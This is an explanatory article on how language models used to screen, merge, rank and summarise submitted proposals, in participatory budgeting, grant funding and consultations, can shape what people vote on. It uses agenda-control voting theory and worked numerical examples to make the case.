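# How language models fail when they filter, rank or summarise proposals before people vote

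## From submitted proposals to a vote: where language models are used

Cities, research funders and online communities often invite people to submit proposals and then hold a vote on some of them. A proposal may be a motion, a building project, a grant application or a policy statement, and the person who wrote it is its submitter. When there are more proposals than voters can read, someone has to choose which ones go to a vote, put them in order and summarise each one. The resulting set of proposals, with their order and wording, is the agenda. A person, body or model that decides which proposals reach the agenda is a gatekeeper. Gatekeepers have traditionally been clerks, committees and volunteers, but in the past few years institutions have begun to use language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for parts of this work.

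Participatory budgeting, in which residents propose and choose projects for a share of a public budget, gives an idea of the scale. The figures below for Valencia, Paris and Munich come from *Fair Feed Ranking for Participatory Budgeting* (Hausladen, 2026). Those for Boston come from *Ideas in Action* (2026), by the city's Office of Participatory Budgeting, and those for Cambridge, Massachusetts, come from the City of Cambridge (2026).

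| City and cycle | Submitted | On the final ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Valencia, 2025–26 | 2,776 | 458 |
| Paris, 2025 | 2,079 | 261 |
| Boston, 2025–26 | 1,203 | 13 |
| Cambridge, 2025–26 | over 1,100 | 20 |
| Munich, 2025 | 1,043 | 20 |

In Boston, 4,919 residents voted on 13 proposals, and eight won funding. The 13 had been developed from 1,203 ideas, mostly in forums where some 200 residents and 25 city employees sorted and reworked them. Most of the choosing was therefore over before voting began, although fewer ideas were rejected than the drop from 1,203 to 13 suggests, because many probably survived inside a broader proposal.

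People did most of this work. In Cambridge, nearly 80 volunteers spent October to February on it. In Munich, a city review let 459 proposals through, and residents picked the last 20 by liking proposals on the city's website. In *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting*, Zambrano, Contet and colleagues (2025) describe the usual shortlisting stage as obscure and poorly documented, with committees that work without clear objectives. They argue that a documented algorithm could be more transparent.

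### What a language model does with a proposal

A language model is a program that uses patterns from a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. By repeating this step many times, it produces whole answers, summaries and verdicts. The user supplies a prompt, which contains both the instructions and the material they apply to. A screening prompt might consist of a city's eligibility rules, the full text of one proposal, and a request to answer "eligible" or "not eligible" with a reason. The operator is the organisation that chooses the model, writes the prompt and sets the cut-offs.

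The model receives the rules and the proposal as one continuous text, with no strict separation between them. Rewording the rules can change the answer. Running the same prompt again can also change it, because the software usually picks among likely words partly at random. A prompt also has a maximum length, so when the submissions do not fit, the operator splits them into batches, and no single answer draws on all of them.

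### Who uses them, and why

Organisations usually use language models at this stage because of the volume of proposals. Applications to 12 research funders rose by 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI). The rise ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who did the analysis, suspect that applicants' own use of AI explains much of the growth, but they cannot yet confirm this. Times Higher Education reported in *New AI agents pose 'existential threat' to how grants are awarded* (2026) that early data for 2026 suggest even faster growth.

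Weak applications are also becoming rarer. Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026) reports that only 5% fell short of the quality threshold in 2025, compared with 20% in 2018. With so few weak applications to remove, a filter that has to halve the pile must reject good ones.

The Spanish funder La Caixa already uses language models to identify and reject applications that are unlikely to succeed, with a quick human review to catch mistakes, according to *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026). In September 2026 UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, announced a trial to compare AI assessments of past applications with the decisions it made on them.

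Public consultations pose the same problem for governments. The United Kingdom runs around 500 a year and spends an estimated £20 million on analysing them, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. A government tool called Consult grouped more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, Horton reported in *Government-built AI 'Consult' Saves Thousands of Staff Days* (2025). Departments now have to join a waiting list for it, and the sign-up page, *Consult* (2026), gives 2027 as the date for a rollout across government. Local councils have tried a similar tool, PlanAI, on comments about their development plans. In *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), the housing ministry, MHCLG, put the efficiency gain at around 90%, but added that redacting, formatting and rerunning took some councils two to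 three weeks.

Grant rounds and consultations only partly resemble a public vote. In those processes, a panel or an official makes the decision and can check the original text when a summary looks odd, which few voters will do.

On online deliberation platforms, language models are used closer to the vote. In Bowling Green, Kentucky, they wrote the report on 3,940 ideas that about 8,000 residents had commented and voted on. In a project that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, describes in *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI*, AI wrote the propositions themselves, based on conversations with over 2,500 Americans who then voted on them. Research systems such as the Habermas Machine draft statements meant to express what a group can agree on. In token-holder organisations, members own digital tokens that carry votes on matters such as how to spend a common treasury. Developers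 there are building agents that read proposals and vote on a member's behalf.

### One proposal on its way to the ballot

These jobs can form a screening pipeline, a chain of automated steps that turns raw submissions into an agenda. For example, a city might use a language model for every step in choosing 20 of 1,000 submissions for the ballot. One resident might ask for shaded benches, with backs and armrests, along the walk from a senior centre to a clinic.

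Intake turns free text, perhaps in several languages, into a record with fixed fields. In the budget votes that Zambrano and colleagues studied, these were typically a name, a description, a category, a place and a cost. Here the model files the benches under "street furniture", though "health" or "older people" would fit as well, and voters who browse only those headings won't see them. Planners in Greenwich, one of the councils in the MHCLG pilot, found similar mistakes. PlanAI had matched some comments to the wrong policies, and overlapping policies made the problem worse. At intake, the submitter can still catch such a mistake. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026), a paper on choosing arguments for deliberative polls, would let a model help people say what they mean as long as they can see and contest the result, but would not let it decide unaccountably which of those views others see.

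The next step merges duplicates, reducing a thousand records to a shorter list with one entry for each group of similar proposals. *Consult* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes the equivalent steps for consultation responses. The tool used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One prompt extracted topics from each batch of responses, a second combined these topics into a much smaller master list, a third reworded that list, and a fourth matched every response to the topics on it. In the imaginary city, these steps turn eleven requests for seating into "more public benches", which leaves out the armrests and the clinic. A voter cannot tell that eleven people asked, or that one of them wanted something rather different.

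The filter checks each remaining proposal against rules on legality, cost and the city's powers, and returns a yes or a no. Voters do not see a rejected proposal, or learn that it existed, unless the city publishes a list of rejections. Many rejections will be right. A false rejection removes a proposal that voters would have supported had they seen it, and such errors are hard to count because nobody votes on rejected proposals. Zambrano and colleagues faced this problem because they could not get the full lists of submissions and had to test their methods on proposals that had already passed a human shortlist.

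Scoring gives each remaining proposal a number, for example for feasibility or expected popularity, and ranking sorts the proposals by that number. The city puts the top 20 on the ballot. If the twentieth proposal scores 71.2 and the twenty-first scores 71.1, an almost meaningless difference keeps the twenty-first off the ballot, and voters don't see the scores. Order matters even without a cut-off, because people online rarely look past the first page of results. For this reason, Hausladen treats the ordering of a long list as a form of agenda-setting power.

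In the summarising step, the model reduces the full text of each of the 20 proposals to a title and a couple of sentences. Most of what is lost is the submitter's reasons, along with any conditions and doubts. Beth Simone Noveck argues in *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, 2026) that when governments listen through AI, each act of compression determines what becomes visible and what disappears.

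The ballot lists these 20 summaries in some order and looks complete to the voter. The marked ballots determine the winners, but even an honest count can only select from these 20.

Small losses at each step add up. Suppose that merging, filtering, scoring and summarising each independently ruin the chances of 5% of the proposals that voters would have liked. Then 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, of those proposals are lost by the time anyone votes, even though each step could be described as 95% accurate.

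### Four sources of failure

When a popular proposal never gets its chance, the cause matters, because a cure for one cause may do nothing about another.

Some failures are unintended errors that favour nobody in particular. Zambrano and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large 3 to pick the most popular projects from six past budget votes in Toulouse, Wroclaw and Warsaw. The picks matched the real favourites hardly better than chance. Giving the models a list of the previous vote's winners made the picks worse, partly because the models then invented more entries. Both models are weaker than the best of late 2026, and they did much better when the researchers gave them past results and asked them to estimate each project's votes, so the finding mainly shows the risk of careless prompting. It is also not always clear what counts as an error. In DSIT's test of GPT-4o, completed in November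 2024, the model chose the same themes as a senior adviser 62% of the time. Two human colleagues matched the adviser 70 to 73% of the time, but they agreed with each other only 62% of the time.

Systematic bias is error in a consistent direction. If a model gives lower scores to proposals in clumsy English, everyone who writes that way is at a slight disadvantage every time. Running the model again and averaging the scores reduces random error but doesn't remove this bias. DSIT lists systematic bias among the risks of its own tool, especially where responses touch on race, gender or social class.

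Submitters can also influence the pipeline once they know or guess what it rewards. Munich provides an example without a language model. Its website lets residents sort proposals by number of comments, and Hausladen found that in the 2026 round a single account wrote around 40% of all comments, mainly on its own proposals and those of one other account. Whatever the motive, such comments move a proposal up that list. When a model scores the text of proposals, submitters can also tailor that text to raise their scores.

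The operator can also change the agenda, by editing a sentence in the prompt or moving a cut-off. An operator with its own aims is an agenda setter in the full sense, someone who chooses what people vote on, or in what order, and may care about the result. But operators without such aims have to make these choices too. For instance, some of PlanAI's first reports did not distinguish issues that drew many responses from those that drew only a few, until the team changed the settings. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that the collective will does not exist independently of the procedure that produces it. On that view, no configuration is neutral, and the most an operator can do is make its choices explicit. They also warn against letting such tools produce binding decisions.

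### Deciding a vote without casting one

A little voting theory explains why this stage matters so much. A preference ordering is one voter's ranking of the options from best to worst. Under majority rule, an option wins a contest between two if more than half the voters prefer it. Under plurality rule, each voter names one option, and the option with the most votes wins, even if it gets well under half of them.

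Suppose that 100 residents have money for one project and hold these preference orderings:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Playground | Benches | Trees |
| 35 | Benches | Trees | Playground |
| 25 | Trees | Benches | Playground |

Under plurality rule with all three projects on the ballot, the playground wins with 40 votes, although 60 of the 100 voters prefer the benches to it. If the gatekeeper leaves out the trees, their 25 supporters move to the benches, which win by 60 to 40. If the gatekeeper leaves out the benches instead, the trees beat the playground by the same margin. The gatekeeper's choice of agenda therefore determines which of the three projects wins, even though voters' preferences stay the same and the votes are counted correctly.

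To do this on purpose, a gatekeeper needs a fair idea of how people will vote, and a model that predicts vote counts from earlier elections supplies part of it. It can also happen by accident, without anyone knowing how people will vote. If a model wrongly merges the trees into another greenery project, and that project then fails the filter, the benches get the money.

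## What control of the agenda can do to a majority vote

In the playground example, the gatekeeper changed the winner by leaving a project off the ballot. An agenda setter can sometimes do the same by changing only the order of the votes, with every proposal still on the agenda. This is possible when the preferences of the majority run in a circle. Suppose that 100 voters have to choose one of three proposals:

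| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | A | B | C |
| 33 | B | C | A |
| 32 | C | A | B |

A beats B by 67 votes to 33, because the groups of 35 and 32 both prefer A to B. B beats C by 68 to 32. But C beats A by 65 to 35. Social choice theorists, who study how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, call this a majority cycle. When a cycle includes all the proposals, there is no Condorcet winner, which is a proposal that beats every other one in a head-to-head majority vote.

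Now suppose that the voters decide between two of the proposals first and then put the winner against the third. Suppose also that they vote sincerely, which means that in each vote they back whichever of the two options they prefer. There are three possible orders:

| First vote | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B, 67–33 | C beats A, 65–35 | C |
| B beats C, 68–32 | A beats B, 67–33 | A |
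| C beats A, 65–35 | B beats C, 68–32 | B |

The proposal introduced last always wins, because the first vote has already removed the only proposal that could beat it. Whoever sets the order therefore picks the winner. The voters would probably not notice anything odd, since they would see only two votes, each decided by a majority of about two to one.

Participatory budgeting ballots usually list all the projects at once, so the order of the list can't affect the result in this way. The example applies to councils, members' meetings and other bodies that vote on motions one at a time, if they let software set the order.

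### McKelvey's theorem

A cycle among three proposals needs a particular mix of voters, but cycles become much harder to avoid once proposals can differ in more than one respect. The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed this in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976).

The theorem uses a spatial model of voting, in which each possible policy is a point. If a council has to decide how much to spend on parks and on roads, every pair of amounts is a point on a plane. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers policies closer to it. If there are at least two dimensions, people vote sincerely, and no policy is a Condorcet winner, an agenda setter can get from any policy to any other through a finite series of majority votes.

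The theorem requires that there be no Condorcet winner. This is usually true with two or more dimensions, because a Condorcet winner then exists only if the voters' ideal points balance around a single point, as they do when they lie in opposite pairs. The theorem does not apply with one dimension, such as the size of a single budget. In that case the median voter, who has as many people wanting less as wanting more, has an ideal point that beats every other option.

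Splitting a sum of money shows what such a series of votes can look like. Three districts with one vote each share a budget of 100, and each votes for any change that gives it more:

| | North | Centre | South | Districts in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 34 | 33 | 33 | |
| After vote 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 | North and Centre |
| After vote 2 | 99 | 0 | 1 | North and South |
| After vote 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Centre and South |

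A setter who favours North stops after the second vote. If a setter continues to the third, 70 of the 100 are wasted and every district is worse off than at the start, even though a majority approved each step. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that an agenda of two-way votes can reach virtually any point, including ones that everybody likes less than some alternative. The proof no longer assumes that voters judge policies by distance. It requires only that their preferences are continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally.

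The theorem proves that a path exists. It does not predict that real assemblies wander from one policy to another, and it gives no reason to think that a setter could find the path. To use it, a setter would have to know everyone's preferences, hold as many votes as the path requires and keep rival proposals out. The voters would also have to vote on each proposal without asking where the series was heading. Software that predicts preferences might help with the first requirement but not the others.

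The number of votes needed to move a policy far from the centre can be a serious obstacle for an agenda setter. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller analysed this using the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line with at least half of the voters' ideal points on it or to one side, and at least half on it or to the other. The yolk is small when the ideal points are nearly balanced. A policy can beat another only if it lies at most two yolk radii further from the yolk's centre. If the radius is 2, a setter who starts at the centre and wants to finish 40 units away needs at least ten successful votes. Moving towards the centre is much easier, so Feld and colleagues expect plausible agendas to end near it.

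Political scientists also disagree about how often cycles occur in practice. William Riker thought they were common enough to undermine the idea of a popular will, while Gerry Mackie argued there were hardly any convincing cases. Ingham (2013) thinks Mackie greatly overstates this objection, and sees no solid evidence for the popular idea that discussion before a vote makes cycles rarer. Anyone designing a ballot would be unwise to assume either that cycles are everywhere or that they never happen.

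### One proposal, take it or leave it

An agenda setter can have a great deal of power even when majority preferences don't form a cycle. The standard model comes from *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978). The setter puts a single proposal to the voters, who can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, the status quo takes effect. The law usually fixes the status quo in advance, for example as last year's budget or no budget at all.

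Suppose that the decision is about one amount of spending. The median voter's ideal is m, the status quo q is below m, and the setter's ideal s is above m. Preferences are symmetric, so that a voter minds 10 too much exactly as much as 10 too little. A voter then accepts a proposal p above q if p is at least as close to his or her ideal as q is. This is true of everyone whose ideal is at or above the midpoint between the two, (p + q)/2. The proposal gets its majority as long as the median voter is one of these people:

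m ≥ (p + q)/2, which is the same as p ≤ 2m − q.

The setter wants to get as close to s as possible. So the setter proposes s if s is no larger than 2m − q, and otherwise proposes 2m − q.

With m = 50, q = 20 and s = 90, the largest amount that can pass is 2 × 50 − 20 = 80, so the setter proposes 80. The median voter gains nothing from the vote, because 80 and the status quo of 20 are both 30 away from that voter's ideal of 50. If anyone could make a rival proposal, 50 would beat 80 easily.

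The result depends heavily on what happens after a rejection:

| Status quo (q) | Largest amount that can pass (2m − q) | Setter's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 |
| 10 | 90 | 90 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 |
| 30 | 70 | 70 |
| 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |

The worse the status quo is, the worse a proposal voters will accept to avoid it. Romer and Rosenthal proved a version of this without assuming symmetry. They assumed only that each voter has one ideal amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it in either direction. Their main version also has a simpler setter, who wants the largest budget that will pass. They had in mind someone like a school superintendent, who may sincerely think that more spending is good for the community.

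One of their examples is a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the department can get approved. If the bridge is bad enough, every voter would prefer a cheaper replacement, yet a majority still votes for the expensive one because the only alternative is to keep the old bridge. They applied the same reasoning to zero-base budgeting, a reform that makes public agencies justify their whole budget from nothing. Its supporters hoped it would cut waste, but a fallback budget of zero may help an agency get more money if the agency controls the proposal and nobody wants its service to disappear.

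This model fits any yes-or-no vote on a single text. It applies when a token-holder organisation votes on one spending plan, or when a group can only adopt or reject a consensus statement like those the Habermas Machine drafts. It fits a ballot with 20 projects less well, since voters who dislike one project can support another.

### Evidence from school budgets

Oregon's school districts were an unusually good test of the model. Each year, a school board that wanted to spend more than a legal limit had to ask the voters. If the voters refused, the district fell back on that limit, which depended on a figure from 1916 and grew by 6% a year. Some districts therefore had a comfortable fallback and many had none, largely because of what their predecessors had spent half a century earlier. If the setter had no special power, the fallback should not have affected the budgets that voters approved.

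Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. They estimated that a district needed a fallback budget of about $211 per pupil to keep its schools open. Districts just below this line proposed budgets about 14% higher than similar districts just above it. The sample was small, and the standard error implies a range of roughly 4% to 25%, but the effect is in the direction the theory predicts. The threat of closure was also real, since a few districts closed their schools for several months after failed votes.

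The voters were also poorly informed about the fallback. The state gave districts an average of $229 per pupil, but people voted as if this money did not exist. Ladha and colleagues estimate that this raised proposed spending by about 30%, because the state's money came on top of what voters thought they were approving. Overlooking the money also made the fallback look worse than it was. *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information* (Banks, 1990) analyses a version of the model in which only the setter knows what will happen after a rejection, so sensible voters treat the proposal itself as a clue to the fallback. When a language model prepares the material for a yes-or-no vote, its description of the status quo could matter as much as its description of the proposal.

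Comparing districts in a single year can't rule out that those with low fallbacks differed in some other way. A change in the law is a better test. From 1987 to 1990, Oregon's "safety net" guaranteed that a district whose voters said no could spend at least as much as the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this sharply limited the use of the fallback as a threat. The formula implies this, since 2m − q falls towards m as q rises towards m.

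District size also seems to matter. In a study of 544 New York districts in 1975–76, Romer, Rosenthal and Munley found that large districts behaved more like budget-maximisers, while small districts' proposals were closer to what the median voter wanted. In *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, Stevens and Mason (1996) likewise found that large Oregon districts used the threat of closure between 1981 and 1986 to get more spending than voters wanted. Their study is useful support because the model's inventors did much of the other testing themselves.

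The agenda setters in all of these studies were officials with a fairly obvious interest in larger budgets, so the findings apply to an operator with a stake in the result, but much less to a model that has merely misread a proposal.

### The power to block and the power to propose

Many gatekeepers can block proposals but can't write them. Denzau and Mackay (1983) analysed this weaker power in legislatures in *Gatekeeping and Monopoly Power of Committees*. In the simplest case, a committee decides whether a bill reaches the full assembly, whose members can then amend it as they like. They will amend it to match the median member's ideal, so the committee lets the bill through only if it prefers that result to the status quo.

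Suppose, as before, that the median is at 50 and the status quo is at 20. A committee whose ideal is 90 lets the issue through and ends up with 50, though it would have got 80 if it could make a take-it-or-leave-it proposal. A committee whose ideal is 30 prefers 20 to 50, so it keeps the issue off the agenda, and the status quo survives even though a majority wants to change it.

Blocking is also wasteful. With an ideal of 30, the committee and the median member would both prefer 30 to the status quo of 20, but the committee can't offer 30 without risking 50. Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel (2006), in *Gatekeeping*, compared this arrangement with an ordinary veto, which the same committee would use after the assembly had settled on a bill. The table adds the veto to the example:

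| What the committee can do | Result if its ideal is 30 | Result if its ideal is 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Make one proposal that nobody can amend | 30 | 80 |
| Block the issue in advance | 20 | 50 |
| Veto the finished bill | 40 | 50 |

With the veto, the assembly knows that a committee with an ideal of 30 will refuse anything above 40, so it passes 40. The committee is no worse off than under the status quo, since both amounts are 10 from its ideal, and the median member is much better off. Such results led Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel to ask why any group would give someone the power to block proposals in advance. They surveyed the written rules of governments and found that this power was rare or nonexistent.

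Legislators can often bypass a committee that seems able to keep a bill from reaching a vote. In the US House of Representatives, a majority of members can sign a discharge petition to pull a bill out of committee. Shepsle and Weingast (1987), in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, argued that committees owe much of their influence to a veto late in the process, when the two chambers reconcile their versions of a bill. An automatic filter with no appeal therefore has a power that legislatures have mostly avoided writing into their rules.

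Blocking also becomes more like proposing when there are many submissions. Suppose residents have sent in budgets of 30, 50 and 80, and the gatekeeper would like 90. The gatekeeper can block 30 and 50, which leaves voters to choose between 80 and the status quo of 20. The gatekeeper then has the same influence as the setter in Romer and Rosenthal, without having written a proposal. With a thousand submissions, at least one will usually be close to what a biased gatekeeper wants.

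### A flying club chooses its aircraft

Charles Plott, an economist, and Michael Levine, a lawyer, had the chance to try agenda control on a large flying club they belonged to, as they describe in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). The club was going to choose a new fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. Earlier meetings had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, about which members still disagreed strongly. Plott and Levine had their own favourites and were in a position to shape the agenda.

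There were a few hundred possible fleets, too many to vote on one by one, so the agenda divided them into groups and each vote removed a whole group. Even someone who knows exactly which fleet they want can find it hard to decide how to vote on a group. One member might vote for the group with their favourite, while another might vote against the group with the fleet they like least. Plott and Levine assumed that each member would follow one of several such rules with a certain probability. They could then predict how the club would vote under different agendas and choose one that favoured the fleet they themselves wanted.

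The playground example shows how the wording of the categories can decide the result. The playground was the first choice of 40 residents, the benches of 35 and the trees of 25, but the benches are the Condorcet winner because they beat each of the others head to head. Suppose the city first asks whether the money should go to the park (the playground or the trees) or to the streets (the benches). If people vote for the group that contains their favourite, the park wins by 65 to 35, and the trees then beat the playground by 60 to 40. If the city instead first asks whether to build something or plant something, building wins by 75 to 25, and the benches then beat the playground.

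The club chose a fleet that suited Plott and Levine, but one success could have been luck. So they ran experiments in which groups voted under different agendas and members earned money based on the option their group chose. Payment let the researchers know each person's preferences, which they could only guess at in the club. Plott and Levine concluded that the club's decision was no accident, but they limited the claim to a range of circumstances whose boundaries they did not yet know.

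A city with a thousand submissions is more like the club than a legislature, because both the city and the club have to sort a huge number of options into groups before anyone can vote. But Plott and Levine designed their agenda with a result in mind, while a language model that sorts proposals into categories may produce an equally influential agenda without anyone having checked which result it favours.

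### What limits an agenda setter

A Condorcet winner beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote, so once it is on the agenda, it wins a series of such votes whether it comes in first or last. An agenda setter who wants a different result has to keep it off the agenda or change the voting method. It can lose under plurality rule or when people vote between groups of options.

Laboratory committees seem to choose Condorcet winners fairly reliably. *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules* (Kormendi and Plott, 1980) compared committees under simple majority rule with committees under a closed rule, which restricts the alternatives that members can bring to a vote. Under both rules, the core predicted the committees' choices fairly accurately. The core is the set of options that no group with the power to replace them would want to replace, and under majority rule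 it includes any Condorcet winner.

The right to amend can also take away much of a setter's power. If any voter can amend a proposed budget of 80 to 50, the setter can't make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Amendment helps less in a cycle, because some majority always wants another change, and whoever makes the last amendment has the advantage. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, considered voting on one dimension at a time as a way out. If a council decides parks spending first and roads spending afterwards, and amendments have to stay on the subject, each amount can settle at the median. This rule stops voters from trading one dimension against the other, and those trades keep the cycles going.

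Voters can also protect themselves by looking ahead. In the three-way cycle, suppose that A meets B first and the winner then meets C. If everyone votes sincerely, C wins. But strategic voters know that C would beat A but lose to B, so they treat the first vote as a choice between C and B, and B wins by 68 to 32. The 35 people who like A best vote against it to avoid C, their last choice.

Strategic voting defeats a setter who wants C only if the setter failed to plan for it. The setter could put B against C first and leave A until last. B would lose to A in the final vote, while C would beat A, so strategic voters treat the first vote as a choice between A and C, and C wins by 65 to 35. With three proposals in a cycle, the setter can still get any result by choosing a different order.

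When there are many possible policies, voters who look ahead do limit what the setter can reach. In *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1984), Shepsle and Weingast found that the setter can reach a policy only if it beats the status quo directly or beats another policy that does. The setter can no longer use the long paths in McKelvey's theorem, although the agenda still matters.

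Later work attributes somewhat more power to the setter. Most of the early results assumed amendment agendas, in which single options are voted on in pairs. In *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987) pointed out that legislatures often use other kinds, and found that the agenda has more influence, even over strategic voters, when every type common in parliamentary practice is allowed.

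*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who looks at the new status quo after each vote and writes the next proposal to suit it, rather than publishing a list in advance. The voters are strategic, and the setter can't commit to any later proposal. Even so, the setter always gets their favourite policy, whatever the starting point, as long as a condition called manipulability holds. Roughly, this means that unless the setter's favourite is already in force, there is some change that both the setter and a majority would like. Many decisions with several dimensions meet this condition, including ones about how to divide money.

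These two ways of setting an agenda correspond to different uses of AI. A city that publishes a fixed ballot gives voters a chance to work out what outcome it will lead to. A platform on which a model drafts a new proposal after every round of voting is closer to the setter in Ali and colleagues, at least if its operator wants a particular result. Strategic voting is probably a weak protection in either case, because most residents have little idea how thousands of others will vote and so have no good way to predict the outcome.

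### When the gatekeeper errs without an aim

So far we have assumed that the setter wants a particular outcome and knows how to get it. A model may misfile a proposal or give it an odd score without any such goal, and if its errors are random, the theory predicts less harm. In the three-way cycle, a random order makes each proposal equally likely to win. The result is arbitrary, but it does not favour any group over many votes. If the agenda includes a Condorcet winner, a random order of head-to-head votes does no harm, because that proposal wins in any order.

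Random errors in a take-it-or-leave-it proposal also do less damage. In the example with the median at 50 and the status quo at 20, a faulty system might propose any amount between 0 and 100 with equal probability. Voters accept anything between 20 and 80, so 60% of proposals pass. Including the cases where the proposal is rejected, the result is on average 21 away from what the median voter wants, compared with 30 under the setter who proposed 80. If the system makes five random proposals in a row, and each one that passes becomes the new status quo, the average distance falls to about 8, because voters accept only proposals that move the result closer to what the median voter wants.

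Something like this correction happened in Oregon. Ladha and colleagues estimate that a school board that misjudged the voters and asked for $50 per pupil too much could expect a yes vote of 44.6% instead of 53.5%. Of the 111 districts, 42 lost their first vote. The correction was far from perfect, since 19 of the 42 came back with the same budget or a slightly larger one, and every district eventually got a budget passed. But the voters could at least see the proposal and reject it, whereas they can't see or vote on a proposal that a random error removes before the vote.

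For the harm to stay mild, the errors must also point in all directions. Suppose that the faulty system leans towards large budgets and only proposes amounts between 60 and 100. Nobody intended this lean, and the operator may not know about it. After five proposals, the result is still about 17 from the median on average, twice as far as before. More proposals can't bring it closer than 10, because the system never proposes less than 60, and every budget that passes is larger than the median voter wanted. Voters who want to spend less lose in the same way each time, much as they would if the setter had planned it.

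## Filtering: when a model removes or merges proposals

A filter can keep every proposal that meets eligibility rules, or every proposal that reaches a cut-off score. It can also select a fixed number, such as the 20 on the imaginary city's ballot.

When a model wrongly approves a weak proposal, the effect depends on whether the ballot has a fixed number of places. If every eligible proposal goes on the ballot, the mistake makes it one item longer. If the ballot has only 20 places, the weak proposal displaces a better one, so every false acceptance also causes a false rejection.

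Merging is also a kind of filtering, because at least one of the original texts does not appear on the ballot, even if the operator's records list it as included.

### Removing a proposal that would have lost

Suppose that 100 voters choose one of three proposals under plurality rule:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | B | A | C |
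| 25 | C | B | A |

B is the Condorcet winner, since it beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 75 to 25. But the result of a plurality vote depends on what the filter removes:

| Removed | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A wins with 40 votes, against 35 for B and 25 for C |
| C | B beats A, 60–40 |
| B | A beats C, 75–25 |

As with the trees in the playground example, removing the proposal in last place changes the winner.

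The removal of B is harder to notice, because A wins with or without B on the ballot. But 60 of the 100 voters prefer B to A, and they can no longer show it. A's share of the vote rises from 40% to 75%, which looks like a landslide. Under a voting rule that always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, B would have won on the full ballot, so the removal would also change the winner.

Removing a losing proposal is less likely to change the winner on an approval ballot, where people tick every proposal they find acceptable. If people tick the same proposals whatever else is listed, removing a loser can't change which proposal gets the most ticks. But many city ballots limit the number of ticks, so a voter whose favourite was removed can tick another proposal instead, which could change the winner.

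*Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures* (Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton, 2001) proves that a losing candidate can sometimes change the result by dropping out. The proof covers every ranking-based voting rule for three or more candidates that respects unanimous preferences and does not let one person dictate the result.

### How hard it is to do this on purpose

*How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1992) considers a chair who knows how everyone will vote, wants a particular candidate to win, and can delete a limited number of the others. It proves that choosing the deletions is NP-hard under plurality rule, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The problem is easy if a candidate has to beat all the others head to head to win, because the chair only needs to delete every candidate that beats the favourite.

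They also studied a chair who adds candidates, and found that plurality rule is hard to control this way too. A gatekeeper does something similar when it approves a proposal it should reject. In the example above, B beats A by 60 to 40 if they are the only two on the ballot, but A wins if the gatekeeper lets C through.

*Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2007) studies a chair who only wants to stop one candidate from winning. Choosing which other candidates to delete is also NP-hard under plurality rule. The chair isn't allowed to delete the unwanted candidate, which would make the problem trivial, but a model that filters proposals can delete an unwanted proposal.

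NP-hardness offers little protection when there are few proposals. If the chair has a favourite among 20 proposals, there are 2¹⁹ = 524,288 possible sets of the others to delete, and an ordinary laptop can try them all within minutes. With 1,000 proposals, nobody could try every set, but a chair who wants to remove only two has 498,501 pairs to check, which is no harder than the 20-proposal case. NP-hardness also describes only the worst cases, and many real ones may be easy.

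Hardness gives no protection against accidents either, because a model that removes C after misreading a rule has no calculation to do.

### Merging near-duplicates

Operators have a good reason to merge almost identical proposals, which can split the vote. Suppose 45 voters want a playground and 55 want benches, but the bench supporters are divided 30 to 25 between two similar proposals. Under plurality rule, the playground wins with 45 votes. If the operator merges the bench proposals, benches win 55 to 45.

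Nicolaus Tideman's *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (1987) gives the standard definition of clones, which are proposals that every voter ranks together, with no other proposal in between. A voting rule is independent of clones if an extra copy can't help or hurt the group it belongs to. Plurality rule fails this test because copies split the group's vote. The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a voter's ranking, fails because extra copies can help the group. Instant-runoff voting passes. On approval ballots, duplicates don't split the vote, because people can tick both, but the city may pay for the same thing twice.

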